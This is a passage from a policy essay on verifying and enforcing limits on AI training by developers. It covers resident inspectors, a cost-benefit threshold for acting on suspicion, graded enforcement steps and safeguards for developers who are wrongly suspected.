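The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for high-risk AI organisations. Someone who is on site every day can ask questions without first having a suspicion, and can notice when a team stops attending meetings or a hall closes to most staff. The outside assessors whom OpenAI began to admit in November have some of these advantages, but they are there by agreement with the company, whereas government evaluators would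 be there by law. Government evaluators might still grow too close to the people they watched, a risk an agency could reduce by rotating them. They would also see nothing of a project at a company that the government hadn't identified.

### Whether to act before there is proof

People who favour acting early point to how fast AI training is. The institute could finish a run at California's threshold long before a case as slow as the smuggling prosecutions led to charges. If the finished model is dangerous, punishment afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

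Opponents reply that a system built to act on weak signals will mostly act against innocent people and will give officials a pretext. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could leak secrets and would create some routes to authoritarian abuse, but think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. A government could use inspections to harass a foreign rival's companies or learn their methods, and a company could send in tips about a competitor.

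An investigation can also do harm before it finds anything. The FTC's demand for testimony reached Anthropic on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Neither the subpoenas nor the demand for testimony is a finding that Anthropic broke the law.

Part of the disagreement is about quantities. Let p be the chance that the suspect is guilty, H the harm that an action would prevent if so, and C the cost of the same action to an innocent suspect. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

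p > C / (C + H)

Suppose acting against a guilty institute would prevent $1 billion of harm. A records demand that costs an honest institute $100,000 is then worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above 0.01%. Pausing its 4,000 chips for two weeks would waste about $1.2 million of hardware if the chips last four years, so the chance of guilt would have to exceed 0.12%. Seizing them for a year would waste about $31 million and require a chance above 3%. A buyer flagged by the earlier screen has a 2.2% chance of guilt, so it would face a records demand and perhaps a pause, but not a seizure. These costs leave out lost research and damage to the institute's reputation, which would raise the required chance.

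The formula also shows why the two sides misunderstand each other. Someone who believes that a hidden project could cause human extinction will set H so high that almost any suspicion justifies almost any action, while someone who doubts that danger will see the same policy as confiscation without evidence. Fixed legal standards help because officials don't have to settle that disagreement each time they want to inspect a site.

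### Protecting the wrongly suspected

Graded responses let an enforcer act early without treating suspicion as guilt. It could order the institute to preserve its logs on the day the signal appears, ask for an explanation within a week, and send a specialist if the answer doesn't fit the records. It could then pause new chip deliveries until a set date and would have to justify any extension, while a seizure would require stronger evidence.

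Enforcers need a rule against refusing to cooperate, because otherwise a guilty developer could stop an investigation by declining to answer the first question. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation bodies may presume that a country that refuses is hiding something. Making refusal a separate offence seems safer than presuming guilt, since an honest developer might also refuse in order to protect its secrets. The enforcer could then punish the refusal without claiming to have proved that a secret training run took place.

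Someone outside the investigation should approve the most intrusive steps. In a national system, that would be a judge. Under a treaty, approval could come from Scher's international judge, or from a vote like the one that can stop an abusive chemical weapons inspection. If the monitoring equipment could also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Approval takes time, so a court would need a judge on call and a deadline measured in hours.

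Confidentiality rules can limit what an innocent developer loses. An AI system could screen the code on the developer's premises and report only whether it contained prohibited research, as Scher suggests, so that no inspector would have to read the rest. Inspectors would have to verify that the screening took place and that nobody had tampered with the system. Criminal penalties for leaks would also help, as would keeping the investigation secret until there was a finding.

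An agency that can spend the fines it collects on general enforcement has a financial reason to pursue weak cases. IAPS would therefore restrict the chip programme's fund to paying informants and running the programme. An enforcer could also compensate developers cleared by an investigation. Officials would then consider the cost before ordering a pause, and honest developers would have less reason to resist one.
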